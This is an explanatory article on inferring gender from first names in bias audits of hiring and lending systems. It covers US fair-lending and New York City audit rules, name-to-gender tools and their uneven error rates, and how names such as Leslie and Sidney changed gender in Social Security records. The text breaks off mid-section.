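# Inferring gender from first names in AI bias audits, and how names that change gender over time distort the result

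## Why bias audits infer gender from first names

A bias audit tests whether a decision system, such as a program that ranks job applicants or a model that prices loans, gives different results to different groups. Many audits compare women with men. Often the auditor has no record of anyone's gender and infers it from first names.

Suppose a firm screens job applications with a program and wants to know whether the program passes women as often as men. The firm's files hold each applicant's name, work history and result, but no gender. An auditor therefore labels the applicants using a reference table that lists how many female and male people have each first name. Mary is labelled female and James male. Of 1,000 applicants, the auditor labels 400 female and 600 male. The program passed 120 of those labelled female (30%) and 240 of those labelled male (40%).

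The measured gap is the difference in outcome between people labelled female and people labelled male. If a program passes 30% of the people labelled female and 40% of those labelled male, an auditor can state the gap as a difference (minus 10 percentage points) or as a ratio (0.75). Both are worth reporting, because pass rates of 3% and 4% would give the same ratio but a difference of only one point. When the outcome is a price, such as the interest rate on a loan, the gap is usually the difference between the two groups' averages.

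Bias audits use first names as a proxy for gender, meaning a stand-in for information the auditor lacks. Discrimination lawyers also use the word "proxy" for a neutral-looking criterion that lets a decision-maker sort people by sex or race. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that Illinois bars employers from using zip codes in this way when AI plays a part in employment decisions. A lender that set interest rates by first name would be using a proxy in the lawyers' sense, but an auditor uses the same names afterwards only to measure what women paid.

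The table gives the auditor an ascribed gender, meaning the gender that other people or a record assign to a person or a name, which may differ from the person's own identity. Ascription is common in official data. When an applicant for a home loan in the United States declines to state their sex, the lender must note it as far as possible from "visual observation or surname", under a regulation published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer finance. American surnames seldom indicate sex, so in practice the lender relies on the applicant's appearance. A label based on a first name is an even weaker guess, since the auditor never sees the applicant. It can still be useful in an audit, because a recruiter who favours men acts on the gender that a name suggests, whatever the applicant's identity.

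Some names also shift from one gender to the other over time. In US records, Leslie was mostly a boys' name early in the twentieth century and mostly a girls' name later. An auditor who looks up the name without accounting for birth year will therefore mislabel many people of one generation or the other.

### Three uses of names

The screening firm's check is a record audit, in which the auditor infers the gender of real people in a dataset and compares their outcomes. The aim is to find out whether the women who applied fared as well as the men. Each applicant has a gender, so every inferred label is right or wrong, and in principle the auditor could find out which by asking. A gap in outcomes does not show that gender caused it, because the men may have had more years of experience or applied for different jobs.

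In a name-substitution audit, the auditor changes only the name in an otherwise identical input and compares the system's responses. For example, the auditor might submit the same résumé once under Susan and once under Robert. If the scores differ by more than the system's ordinary variation from run to run, the name caused the difference. There is no real applicant whose gender the auditor could get wrong, so the test depends on which gender the system associates with each name. A reference table can help the auditor pick names, but if the table lists a name as female and the system associates it with men, the test compares two names that the system treats as male.

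An auditor can also classify the names that a model generates. For example, the auditor can prompt a language model for 500 short stories about surgeons and count how many of the surgeons have women's names. This measures how often the model's characters in a given role are women. Perhaps 30% of the surgeons have women's names and 70% have men's, and the gap between those shares is the result. An invented surgeon has no gender beyond what the story gives, so any pronouns in the text are a useful check on the gender inferred from the name. The auditor must also choose what to compare the 30% with, such as an even split or the real share of women among surgeons.

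A record audit and a name-substitution audit of the same firm can give opposite answers without either being mistaken. For example, a screening program might not receive names but mark applicants down for gaps in employment. If more of the women have taken time out to raise children, a record audit will find that women pass less often. A name-substitution audit will find no difference, because changing Susan to Robert doesn't change the program's input. A clean result from swapped names therefore doesn't show how real applicants fared, and auditors need to infer the gender of real people mostly to answer that question.

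### Why loan files lack gender

American law keeps gender out of consumer credit data. Congress first passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to remedy widespread credit discrimination against women, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group. Regulation B, which implements the Act, bars creditors from asking about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex in connection with a credit transaction (CFPB, *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*). This makes it harder for a loan officer to discriminate by sex, but also harder for the lender to find out whether it has discriminated.

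The ban has exceptions, and they decide which lenders need names at all:

- Mortgage lenders must ask, because the regulation requires them to collect the information for monitoring.
- Covered lenders to small businesses must ask about the sex of a firm's principal owners. The CFPB narrowed this requirement in May 2026, and the accounting firm KPMG gives 1 January 2028 as the single date for initial compliance.
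- Any lender may ask as part of a "self-test" of its own compliance, if it tells applicants that they need not answer and why it wants to know.
- An application form may invite the applicant to choose a title such as Ms. or Mr., if the form makes clear that the title is optional.

For car loans, credit cards and personal loans, the lender's file usually has the applicant's name but not their sex. The self-test exception lets lenders ask for it, but applicants may decline, and asking new applicants doesn't fill in the missing data for existing loans.

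The CFPB's archived post *Preventing illegal discrimination in auto lending* describes how a lender can check that its female customers are not paying more than similarly situated men. The bureau was concerned about "dealer markup", the practice of letting car dealerships decide how much interest to add to a loan and rewarding them for adding more. Before the lender can compare prices, it has to calculate how likely each borrower is to be male or female. The bureau wrote that responsible lenders often rely on a public database of first names from the Social Security Administration. The database contains counts of people by gender and year of birth for every name that occurs at least five times for a particular gender in a birth year. The lender calculates the probability from the proportions of women and men with the borrower's first name. Federal agencies typically ran similar analyses when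 they examined non-mortgage lenders, often using the same public data.

The database has a column for year of birth, but by the bureau's account the probability comes from the borrower's first name alone, even though Regulation B does not bar lenders from asking a borrower's age. For race and national origin, the bureau combined surnames with the makeup of the borrower's neighborhood, and it cited research showing that the result correlates highly with what people report about themselves. It cited no such research for gender, perhaps because it thought first names were too obvious a guide to need testing, which is a fair assumption for most names.

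### The credit rules in 2026

The CFPB has since removed much of the federal pressure behind such checks but kept the ban on asking. It proposed revising Regulation B in November 2025 and issued the final rule on 22 April 2026, effective 21 July. The regulation had long included an "effects test", under which a lender could break the law through a practice that was neutral on its face but fell harder on one group, unless the practice met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. Lawyers call this disparate impact. According to the CFPB's summary of *12 CFR Part 1002*, the bureau deleted the test and added a statement that the Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability. Intentional discrimination remains illegal. NCLC, which opposes the new rule, lists the section on what creditors may ask among the parts left unchanged.

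The rule removed the main federal reason for car and credit-card lenders to use a name table. Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, but they have little need of the table because they record applicants' sex. The law firm Venable, in *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), noted that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement. Venable expected some non-mortgage lenders to cut back formal testing, partly because an internal analysis that shows a gap can become evidence in a lawsuit. It thought a wholesale retreat would be unwise, since many large states have fair lending laws that allow claims based on effects, private plaintiffs may still test in federal court whether such claims are allowed, and a later administration could change the rule again.

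The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, D.C., to have the whole rule struck down. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations filed another case in Massachusetts, according to Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs along with the Legal Defense Fund. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* also describes it as the second challenge. A win for the plaintiffs could bring back the effects test, but it would not let a car lender ask every applicant's sex, so lenders that want to check their prices by gender will be working from names whether or not the plaintiffs win.

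### New York City's bar on inferred data

New York City has ruled out the name table for bias audits of hiring tools. Under the city's Local Law 144 of 2021, an employer that uses software to help assess candidates for jobs in the city must first have an independent auditor examine the tool, then renew the audit every year and publish a summary. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023 and explained how it interprets it in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). At a minimum, the auditor must calculate selection or scoring rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, along with an "impact ratio" for each category. An impact ratio is ordinarily one group's rate divided by the rate of the group that did best, which for the screening firm would again be 0.75. The department does not allow employers to infer the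 demographic information used in these figures: "Imputed or inferred data cannot be used to conduct a bias audit."

So if the screening firm is in New York, it cannot label Mary female and James male and submit the result as its annual audit. It needs historical data, meaning data that employers collected while using the tool. If there is too little for a statistically significant audit, the firm may use test data or, under certain conditions, other employers' historical data. Gibson Dunn, in *NYC's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), contrasted these stricter rules with those for the workforce reports that employers file with the federal government, in which an employer may identify a worker's race or ethnicity by observation.

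An audit that doesn't infer gender can also be inaccurate. Suppose 300 of the firm's 1,000 applicants left the question about sex blank. The published summary must include the number of people in an "unknown" category, but the gap is measured only among the other 700. If the program tends to reject people who skip the question, the measured gap may be wrong even if no one is mislabeled. Inferring gender from names would allow the audit to include nearly all of the 300, but it would misclassify some of them. Which error is larger depends on the applicants, and DCWP did not explain in its guidance why it preferred to accept the missing data.

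Auditors might still use names in test data. An obvious way to make a test set is to write résumés and put women's names on some and men's on others, which is a name-substitution audit. The auditor chooses the gender of each name in advance, and so infers nothing about any real applicant. DCWP required only an explanation of where test data came from. Gibson Dunn thought it was unclear whether an employer may create such data artificially, because the department had just forbidden inference.

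The annual audit was still mandatory in August 2026, when Cunningham and Witt reviewed the law and mentioned no amendment. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller judged the city's first two years of enforcement "ineffective", as quoted in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had received very few complaints. It had found few problems in a sample of company websites and audits, but the Comptroller's staff checked the same sample and flagged far more possible violations. The city council has ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, in *Local Law No. 25* (2026).

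Employers outside New York City have reasons to test their tools but no set procedure to follow. Since January 2026, using AI in employment decisions has been a civil rights violation in Illinois if the effect is to discriminate against a protected group. Connecticut requires no audit, but under a law that takes effect in October 2027, its courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they weigh a discrimination claim. Cunningham and Witt advise employers to check for unequal effects even where no law demands a formal audit. The city's ban on inferred data does not apply to these voluntary checks, and an employer that never asked applicants their gender can still run one by inferring gender from first names.

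## How a first name is turned into a gender label

To turn a first name into a gender label, an auditor cleans the name, looks it up in a reference table, calculates what share of people with that name are female, and decides whether the share is high or low enough to justify a label. Some people get the wrong label, and others get none because their record has only an initial, the table lacks their name, or the share is neither high nor low enough.

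### Cleaning the name

Few databases store first names exactly as a reference table lists them, so the auditor has to separate the first name from the surname, make capitals and accents match the table, and choose a rule for compound names. *The landscape of biomedical research*, which labelled authors by gender across millions of medical papers, replaced hyphens with spaces and kept only the first word, so Eva-Maria became Eva and Jose Maria became Jose. Keeping the last word would have turned Jose Maria, a man's name, into Maria, which is usually a woman's name.

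An initial doesn't indicate gender, so the same researchers discarded initials, which left them with a first name for the first author of 64.9% of the papers. West, Jacquet and colleagues (2012), in *The role of gender in scholarly authorship*, suspected that in earlier periods women published under initials more often than men, to avoid discrimination. If so, discarding initials removes a larger share of women than of men from those periods.

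### From counts to a label

From the counts in the reference table, the auditor calculates p(F), the share of a name's bearers whom the table records as female:

p(F) = female bearers / (female bearers + male bearers)

Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, give the example of a table in which 77% of people named Leslie are women, so the probability that a Leslie is a woman, p(F), is 0.77. An auditor can use that probability directly and count 100 Leslies as 77 women and 23 men. This gives a sensible total without assigning a gender to any one person, but estimating a gap in outcomes this way requires special methods.

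More often, auditors apply a threshold. With a threshold of 50%, every Leslie gets a female label, and 23 out of 100 of those labels are wrong. With a threshold of 95%, the auditor labels a name female if p(F) is at least 0.95 and male if it is at most 0.05, and sets aside everyone whose name falls in between, including all the Leslies.

There is no agreed threshold for accepting a label. Most tools default to 50%, according to Lockhart and colleagues. *Exploring individual biases in BCI research and users*, a study of research on brain-computer interfaces, accepted labels with a score of 80% or more, and West and colleagues required 95%. In *Improving fair name-based prediction of gender in scientific communities*, Guariglia Migliore, D'Agostino and colleagues (2025) proposed choosing the threshold by experiment. They check the gender of a sample of people by hand, measure how well the software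 recognises the women and the men, and adjust the threshold until the software does about equally well for both.

A p(F) can also be based on very few people. A name with no men on record has a p(F) of 1 whether it belongs to three women or 30,000. Some services therefore report how many records they found for a name, and a careful auditor sets a minimum number of records.

A larger problem is that p(F) describes the people in the table, who may differ from the people in the audit. Lockhart and colleagues give the example of the American Sociological Association, whose members are 56% women overall, but 83% women in its section on sex and gender and 33% in its section on mathematical sociology. A national table doesn't reflect such differences, which can matter a great deal.

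Suppose that 77 of every 10,000 women and 23 of every 10,000 men nationally are called Leslie. A large engineering firm receives applications from 10,000 women and 90,000 men. If the applicants have typical names, 77 of the women and 207 of the men are called Leslie. An auditor using the national table and a 50% threshold would label all of these Leslies female, although only 27% are women. A stricter threshold only partly fixes this, because a name with a p(F) of 0.95 in the national table would be only about 68% female among these applicants.

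### What a 95% threshold costs

West and colleagues built a table of first names and genders to measure how often women appear as authors in JSTOR, a digital archive of scholarly papers. They took the names from the US Social Security Administration's lists of the 1,000 most popular names for each sex in each year from 1880 to 2010. They pooled the years and labelled a name only if at least 95% of its bearers had the same gender, so they labelled Mary and John but not Leslie or Sidney. The table contained 3,809 female and 3,070 male names.

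The papers had 3.6 million authorships, an authorship being one person's credit on one paper. About 800,000 of these lacked a full first name. West and colleagues labelled 73.3% of the remaining 2.8 million. Another 24.3% had names that were not on the lists, and the threshold excluded only 2.4%, whose names were too common among both genders. In total, a little over 2 million authorships got a label, or about 57% of the original 3.6 million.

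A lower threshold would have recovered at most the 2.4%. A longer list, such as the Social Security Administration's full database, would have helped more, but many foreign names would still have been missing. West and colleagues warned that their data might underrepresent authors of some nationalities. They also expected to undercount women slightly, because people with androgynous names are more likely to be female in any given period. A high p(F) in American records also doesn't prevent errors with names that have another gender abroad, such as Andrea, which counts as a woman's name in the United States but is a man's name in Italy.

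Pooling 130 years of births can also mislabel older people. Suppose 2,000 boys received a certain name before 1930, and 60,000 girls received it after 1970. The pooled p(F) is 0.97, which is above the threshold, so the name is labeled female even though every older bearer is a man.

### What lies behind the tools

Many researchers use a ready-made service instead of building their own name-to-gender table. *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* (Santamaría and Mihaljević, 2018) describes several of the best-known services. The table below adds the Social Security data and two other open sources.

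| Source | Where the names come from | What the user gets | What the user can add to the first name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security baby names | US Social Security records | Counts of girls and boys | Year of birth |
| Genderize.io | Social networks and other online sources | Label, probability, number of records | Country or language |
| Gender API | Government records and social networks | Label, accuracy score, number of records | Country, IP address or browser locale |
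| NamSor | National baby-name statistics and linguistic rules | Score from −1 (male) to +1 (female) | Surname |
| gender-guesser | A dictionary that native speakers checked by hand | One of six categories, such as "mostly female" | Country |
| World Gender Name Dictionary | Name lists from many countries | Probability of each gender | Country |
| Kantrowitz lists in NLTK | One list of female names and one of male names | Presence on either list | Nothing |

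The commercial services had many more names than the free dictionary behind gender-guesser. In January 2018 Gender API had about 1.9 million names, NamSor 1.3 million and Genderize.io 216,000, compared with 45,000 for gender-guesser. But the providers of Genderize.io did not state their exact sources, which made the data hard to assess. The gender-guesser dictionary is open to inspection, although by 2018 nobody had updated it for a decade.

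Mark Kantrowitz's lists, which come with NLTK, a Python toolkit for working with text, are the crudest of these sources. They contain no counts, so an auditor cannot calculate p(F) from them. A name that appears on both lists is ambiguous, and the lists do not show which gender is more common for it.

Of the sources in the table, only the Social Security data let the user specify when a person was born. The options that Santamaría and Mihaljević listed for the commercial services cover place or language, but not year of birth. An auditor who sends "Leslie" to such a service therefore gets the same answer for applicants of every age. Two open tools account for time. The R package `gender` looks up names in Social Security records by year, and a classifier by Van Buskirk and colleagues identifies names whose gender varies between periods.

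### How often the labels are right

Santamaría and Mihaljević also tested five tools on 7,076 names of real people, mostly academic authors. Earlier researchers had established most of these people's gender by hand, from web pages, photographs and pronouns. Santamaría and Mihaljević counted wrong labels separately from missing ones, because reducing one usually increases the other. When they allowed at most 5% wrong labels, Gender API, Genderize.io and NamSor each had a combined rate of wrong and missing labels under 15%. When they required a label for only 75% of the names, the same three services had wrong-label rates below 2%. Gender API did best overall. The predictions were least confident for names of Asian origin.

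Those figures are now mainly of historical interest because the services have kept changing their data. *Inferring gender from first names* (VanHelene, Khatri and colleagues, 2024) compared three tools on more than 32,000 authors of clinical trials from many countries. *Diversity and inclusion*, a later paper that relied on the comparison, gives the overall accuracy as 96.6% for Genderize.io, 96.1% for Gender API and 85.7% for the R package gender, which draws on American records.

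Later studies also tested language models. *Comparative analysis of automatic gender detection from names* (2024) compared two versions of ChatGPT with NamSor and Gender API on 5,779 names. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, November 2026) tested Genderize.io, the R package gender and three language models on 300 authors cited in political science journals, and also looked closely at the names each tool left unlabelled. Each tool's labels matched a research assistant's judgment for 97% or 98% of the authors it labelled.

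The same tools did far worse on 10,000 Chinese names written in Latin letters. Pipal and colleagues deliberately made this test hard, with p(F) between 0.2 and 0.8 for half of the names. Genderize.io labelled 79.3% of the names, and 70.4% of its labels matched the gender of most people with that name. The R package labelled only 3.8% of the names. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 8.2%, and 85.1% of its labels matched the majority. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 28.4%, and 87.7% of its labels matched.

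The language models answered "Unknown" to most of the difficult names, which makes them look more accurate. On the 735 names that both Haiku and Genderize.io labelled, each matched the majority gender 85.4% of the time. Gemini was still more accurate than Genderize.io on the names both labelled, at 87.7% against 80.9%. Averaged over the 10,000 names, even a perfect list of majority genders would correctly label only 79.7% of a name's bearers.

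### Who goes unlabelled

When an auditor sets aside names that the tool can't label, some groups nearly disappear from the audit. Wang, Cervantez and colleagues (2026), in *The Legibility Gap*, ran gender-guesser on the names of 4.5 million scientists. The tool gave a gender for around 90% of Italian, English, German and Nordic names but only about 10% of Thai, Indonesian, Korean and Chinese ones. If an auditor used it at a firm with many Korean and Chinese applicants, the audit would measure the gap between women and men mostly among the other applicants.

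Missing labels can distort a result even when the remaining labels are right. Pipal and colleagues showed this with North Carolina voters who had reported their race. The White voters in their sample were on average 4.3 years older than the Black voters. Haiku left about half of the sample unlabelled, and its labels overstated the age gap by 6.0 years. Most of that error, 4.4 years, came from the missing labels, because the Black voters it marked "Unknown" were older than average. The same could happen with gender if, for example, a screening program treated applicants with unlisted names differently.

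When a figure leaves some people out, those trying to improve it may also overlook them. Some scientists now publish a count of the women and men in their reference lists, usually based on names. Wang and colleagues compared 216 papers that did so with 432 similar papers that did not. In the papers with a count, the share of women's names among cited authors was 7.0 percentage points higher, and the share of names that gender-guesser could not classify was 8.6 points lower. The share of men's names hardly differed. The comparison cannot prove that counting caused these differences, but an employer trying to improve a name-based figure could similarly end up favouring women whose names the tool can label.

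### Checking labels against self-reports

Most of these tests compare a tool's label with another person's judgment, typically made by looking at a web page. Lockhart, King and Munsch instead surveyed the people being labeled. They wrote to 139,882 email addresses of authors in sociology, economics and communication journals, and 19,924 people responded, a rate of 14%. The researchers asked respondents for their gender, with options for man, woman, non-binary and self-description, and asked separately whether they were transgender. They then ran the names through four tools with a 50% threshold and counted a label as wrong if it differed from the person's own answer.

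Genderize.io, the most popular of the four, was wrong for 4.6% of the people it labelled. The R package gender was wrong for 4.4%. Within the Genderize.io result, the error rates varied enormously:

- The tool mislabelled women 3.5 times as often as men. The published counts imply rates of about 7% and 2%.
- It mislabelled 43% of Chinese women and 13% of Chinese men.
- It mislabelled all 139 non-binary scholars, because it offers only two genders.
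- It mislabelled 57% of transgender people. Nearly all of these (92%) were also non-binary, and the rate for transgender men was 8%.
- Among people who had changed their first name, it mislabelled 9% of the women and 1% of the men.

The average error rate is low despite this because it weights each group by its size, and men, the largest group, had a very low error rate. If one person in fifty in a dataset is a Chinese woman, an error rate of 43% among Chinese women adds less than one percentage point to the average. The non-binary scholars also added less than a point, although the tool was wrong about every one of them. Lockhart and colleagues also excluded from the average anyone for whom a tool returned "unknown".

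By a rough calculation from the published figures, about 500 women got a male label and about 200 men got a female one, so a count based on names would have been about 300 women short.

Lockhart and colleagues repeated the analysis with a stricter threshold of 99% and still found large differences between groups. Changing tools did not solve the problem either. According to Pipal and colleagues' summary of the results, the error rate for Chinese women ranged from 43% to 76% across tools. Much of the problem arises before a tool processes the name. For example, the Mandarin names 张伟 (masculine) and 张薇 (feminine) both become Zhang Wei in Latin letters. If a database stores only the Latin form, adding reference data cannot restore the distinction.

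Lockhart and colleagues did not expect the 4.6% to hold for other populations, which will have a different mix of people. They thought the rates for particular groups, such as Chinese women, were more likely to carry over. They ended with five principles for anyone who infers gender or race from names:

1. Be willing not to do it. Researchers seldom guess a person's sexuality or disability from a name, however useful the information would be, and they should not assume that gender is a safe exception.
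2. Match the method to the question. A name indicates how others are likely to see a person, so it suits a study of how people respond to names but not a study of identity.
3. Fit the inference to the population, using knowledge of its naming customs.
4. Use only groups for which the labels are accurate, and accept that some questions will then go unanswered.
5. Use names only for totals and shares, such as the percentage of women in a field, and check those figures by surveying some of the people concerned.

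The last principle is the hardest for a record audit to follow. The auditor has to link each applicant's gender to that applicant's result, and knowing that 40% of applicants are women is not enough to do this. Lockhart and colleagues warn that if researchers use inferred gender as a variable in a regression, its uneven errors become confounded with other traits such as race. The advice to check the labels is easier to follow. An employer can ask a sample of its applicants for their gender and see how often the labels match, and even an American car lender may do so under the self-test exception.

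### Two examples from AI research

Researchers also use these tools on names that language models generate. Kalhor and Bahrak (2025), in *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs*, asked four models to suggest names for people in various academic fields and professions, and for people who liked a certain color or sport. One prompt described a story character who likes green. They ran each of 96 prompts 100 times in Persian and 100 times in English, which produced about 9,600 names per model in each language.

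Persian has no gendered pronouns to check a name against, so the label depends on the name alone. Kalhor and Bahrak sent every name to both Genderize.io and NamSor. The two tools disagreed on 13.16% of the Persian names, mostly rare, archaic or newly emerging ones, and on 3.48% of the English names. Kalhor and Bahrak used Iran's official name registry to settle disagreements but did not consult it when the tools agreed, so any mistake that both tools made would have remained. They also checked a random sample of 200 names by hand. Genderize.io was right about 95% of the Persian names and 98% of the English names, while NamSor was right about 86% and 97.5%.

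Errors of this size cannot explain the most extreme results, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash suggesting no women's names in Persian for engineering and technology or for business and economics. Smaller differences are less certain. Kalhor and Bahrak concluded that the models were more stereotyped in Persian than in English, but three of the four models scored higher in English on the study's own index, which runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for names all of one gender. Random mislabelling makes a one-sided set of names look more evenly split, so it may have lowered the Persian scores a little more than the English ones. The errors may not be random, though. If a model suggests the same name dozens of times in 100 runs, one wrong entry in the reference table can change the result for a whole profession.

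The other example concerns real people. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, a team of OpenAI's economic researchers and the Harvard economist David Deming, estimated the gender mix of the chatbot's users from their first names. They compared the names with several reference tables. An online summary of the paper mentions two of them, the World Gender Name Dictionary and the Social Security lists of popular names. According to Quartz, the team marked names that were missing from the tables or ambiguous as unknown and excluded them.

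Harvard (2025) reported that roughly 80% of weekly ChatGPT users in early 2023 had typically male names. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that typically feminine names made up 37% of classifiable names in January 2024 and 52% in July 2025. Axios' *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing* (2025) opened by reporting that women were now using ChatGPT slightly more than men, but added that the method shows broad trends and is not a scientifically accurate measure of usage by gender.

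The caution matters most for the claim of a female majority, because 52% is close to half. Suppose the tables could not classify one user in three, and 45% of those users were women. Women would then make up just under half of all users. Unclassified names are less likely to explain the rise from 37% to 52%, since that would take a large change in who was excluded. Some change of that kind may have happened, because OpenAI also reported that by May 2025 adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones, and American name lists probably cover the new users' names less well. A real shift towards women is still the most likely explanation for most of the rise.

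## How given names have changed gender in US records

The main evidence on how American names have changed gender is the Social Security Administration's file of first names, which counts girls and boys with each name by year of birth. For 1935, it lists 93 girls and 974 boys named Sidney. The counts come from all applications for Social Security cards, according to the agency's *Baby Names from Social Security Card Applications*, and the May 2026 version covers births from 1880 to 2025.

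The file's cutoff of five bearers protects privacy, according to the Social Security Administration's *Beyond the Top 1000 Names*, but it can also hide a name's less common gender. If parents give a name to 200 girls and four boys in one year, the file lists only the girls, and p(F) comes out as 1 instead of 0.98.

The lists of the 1,000 most popular names, which West and colleagues used, leave out many more people. The 2025 lists cover 75.6% of boys born that year but only 67.3% of girls, because parents choose from a wider range of names for girls. A name can also drop off one sex's list while parents are still using it. Leslie had dropped off the boys' list by 1988, according to the parenting site Romper, so a table made from the 1988 lists would contain no male Leslies.

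Other features of the file affect how an auditor should use it, according to the Social Security Administration's *Background information for popular names*:

- The national file covers only births in the 50 states and Washington, D.C. Immigrants are missing, even if they have Social Security cards.
- The agency removes hyphens and spaces, so Julie-Anne and Julie Anne both count as Julieanne. An auditor who keeps only the first part of a compound name will look up Julie instead.
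- Each spelling is a separate name. Sidney and Sydney have their own counts, and one can change gender without the other.
- The agency does not edit the entries, and the recorded sex is sometimes wrong. If clerks made one mistake per thousand among 20,000 girls with the same name, the file would show 20 boys whom nobody had given that name.

### Why the early years have too few men

People often call the Social Security file "baby names", which Blevins and Mullen (2015), in *Jane, John … Leslie?*, describe as "a serious misnomer". People born in 1900 were already about 35 when Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935. They got into the file only if they applied for a card as adults, and they may have given the name they went by instead of the one on their birth certificate. Blevins and Mullen's R package, `gender`, also draws on older census records.

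Many people born before 1937 never applied for a Social Security number. Some had jobs that Social Security did not cover, and others died before it covered them, according to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Number Holders*. The records became nearly complete only after a 1986 tax law led the government to require children's Social Security numbers on their parents' tax returns. Most parents now apply for their baby's number while the mother and baby are still in the hospital.

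Social Security records include far more women than men from the early birth years. The Social Security Administration's archived table *Number of Social Security card holders born in the U. S.* lists 317,900 women and 162,276 men born in 1900, which makes men 34% of the total. Blevins and Mullen put the figure at 30%, but men's share is not that low for any year in the agency's counts. Women outnumber men in every birth year from 1883 to 1939, but men's share rises from 35% of card holders born in 1911 to 43% for 1912 and 49% for 1930.

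Blevins and Mullen did not know exactly why so many men were missing, but they suggested that more women than men lived long enough to apply, since many early applicants were close to retirement. They recommend using census records instead for births before 1930. Other researchers leave out the early years. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018), a study of bias in the numerical representations that programs use for words, used only births from 1938 onwards.

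### Correcting the sex ratio

Blevins and Mullen's package also corrects the Social Security counts by assuming that equal numbers of girls and boys were born each year. The calculation needs four numbers. For a given birth year, f and m are the numbers of women and men with the name, and F and M are the total numbers of women and men on record. The corrected share is:

p(F) = (f/F) / (f/F + m/M)

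The formula compares how common a name was among women with how common it was among men. Suppose the file has 700,000 women and 300,000 men for one birth year, and 50 of each have a certain name. The raw p(F) is 50%, but the name occurs about 7.1 times per 100,000 women and 16.7 times per 100,000 men. The corrected p(F) is 7.1 / (7.1 + 16.7), or 30%. The name was mostly given to men, and the raw p(F) is too high because so many men are missing from the file.

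The correction can also move a name across a labelling threshold. If 95 women and five men had a certain name in that year, the raw p(F) would be 95%, just high enough for an auditor with a 95% threshold to label it female. The corrected figure would be 89%, which is too low.

The correction makes almost no difference for later births. For 1935, it lowers Sidney's p(F) from 8.7% to 8.6%. In 1940, recorded men outnumber women for the first time since 1882. People born that year turned 86 in 2026, so an audit of current job applicants can ignore the problem, but a historian studying authors born in 1900 has to account for it.

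The assumption of equal births is slightly wrong, since about 51% of card holders born in 2008 are male, but the error is too small to matter. A more serious weakness is that the formula gives the missing men the same mix of names as the men on record. If men whose jobs were not covered tended to have different names, the correction still undercounts those names.

### Leslie, Sidney, Johnnie and Jan

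Leslie is the standard example of a name that changed gender. It was 92% male for births in 1900, 52% female in 1950 and about 96% female in 2000, according to Blevins and Mullen. In 1902 it ranked 85th among boys' names but only 532nd among girls' names, Romper reported. The shortage of men in the early records has little effect on these ranks, because boys' and girls' names are ranked separately.

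Blevins and Mullen use the term "Leslie problem" for the errors that arise when someone looks up such a name without regard to date.

The table below shows how p(F) changed for several names. The counts for Johnnie come from Misa (2024), *Women’s Participation in Computing*, and the other figures from Blevins and Mullen.

| Name | p(F) by year of birth |
|---|---|
| Leslie | 8% in 1900, 52% in 1950, 96% in 2000 |
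| Sidney | 9% in 1935, 61% in 2012 |
| Madison | 0% in 1934, 91% in 1990 |
| Morgan | 0% in 1948, 19% in 1970 |
| Johnnie | 26% in 1960 |
| Jan | 82% in 1965, 14% in 1998 |

US records list 9,413 boys and 697 girls named Sidney for the 1930s, so an auditor would usually be right to label a Sidney born in that decade male. By 2012, most babies named Sidney were girls, but nearly four in ten were boys, so even an auditor who knew that a Sidney was born that year would often guess the gender wrong.

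In 1960 parents gave the name Johnnie to 1,131 boys and 405 girls, so anyone who labels all the Johnnies born that year male mislabels about a quarter of them. Knowing the year of birth doesn't help, because both boys and girls were given the name in the same year.

Jan moved the other way, from mostly female to mostly male. Blevins and Mullen suspect it is two names, an English one for girls and a Scandinavian one for boys. If English-speaking parents stopped using Jan for daughters while a few families of Scandinavian descent kept using it for sons, p(F) would fall even though nobody had changed their mind about the name's gender.

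### How many names changed, and in which direction

FlowingData's *The Most Gender-Switched Names in US History* (2019) looked for every name whose majority changed from one sex to the other between 1930 and 2018. It found 2,987 out of 95,137, or about 3%. Many of these names are very rare because the search included every name in the file.

Few of the biggest changes involved a name that was common for one sex passing to the other. Ashley was an uncommon boys' name before it became a very popular girls' name, and Madison has a similar history. A table that pools all years will label the older male Ashleys female, but there aren't many of them. Names with large numbers of both sexes can produce more errors. FlowingData ranked names by how evenly the sexes were matched at their peaks and by how many babies were involved. Casey came first, followed by Jackie and Kerry, but even Casey remained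 a boys' name when it became popular for girls.

In *Temporal Analysis and Gender Bias in Computing*, Misa (2022) measured the direction of the changes more systematically by comparing names in the Social Security file for the birth years 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000. Misa identified 300 names with a measurable gender shift between 1925 and 1975 and looked closely at the 50 with the largest shifts. Some names became more male, but the overall movement was towards female.

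Because of this net female shift, a table of recent births mislabels older men whose names later became female more often than older women whose names later became male. A count of women in an older generation therefore tends to be too high, which is why Misa questions some estimates of how many women worked in early computing.

### Why names tend to move towards girls

The sociologist Stanley Lieberson and two graduate students, Susan Dumais and Shyon Baumann, published the best-known explanation in the *American Journal of Sociology* in 2000. Harvard Magazine's *The Half-life of Robin and Kim* describes their work. The researchers studied the names of almost 11 million babies born in Illinois between 1916 and 1989, along with data from 1995. They included only white births because Black parents had invented so many new names since the 1960s.

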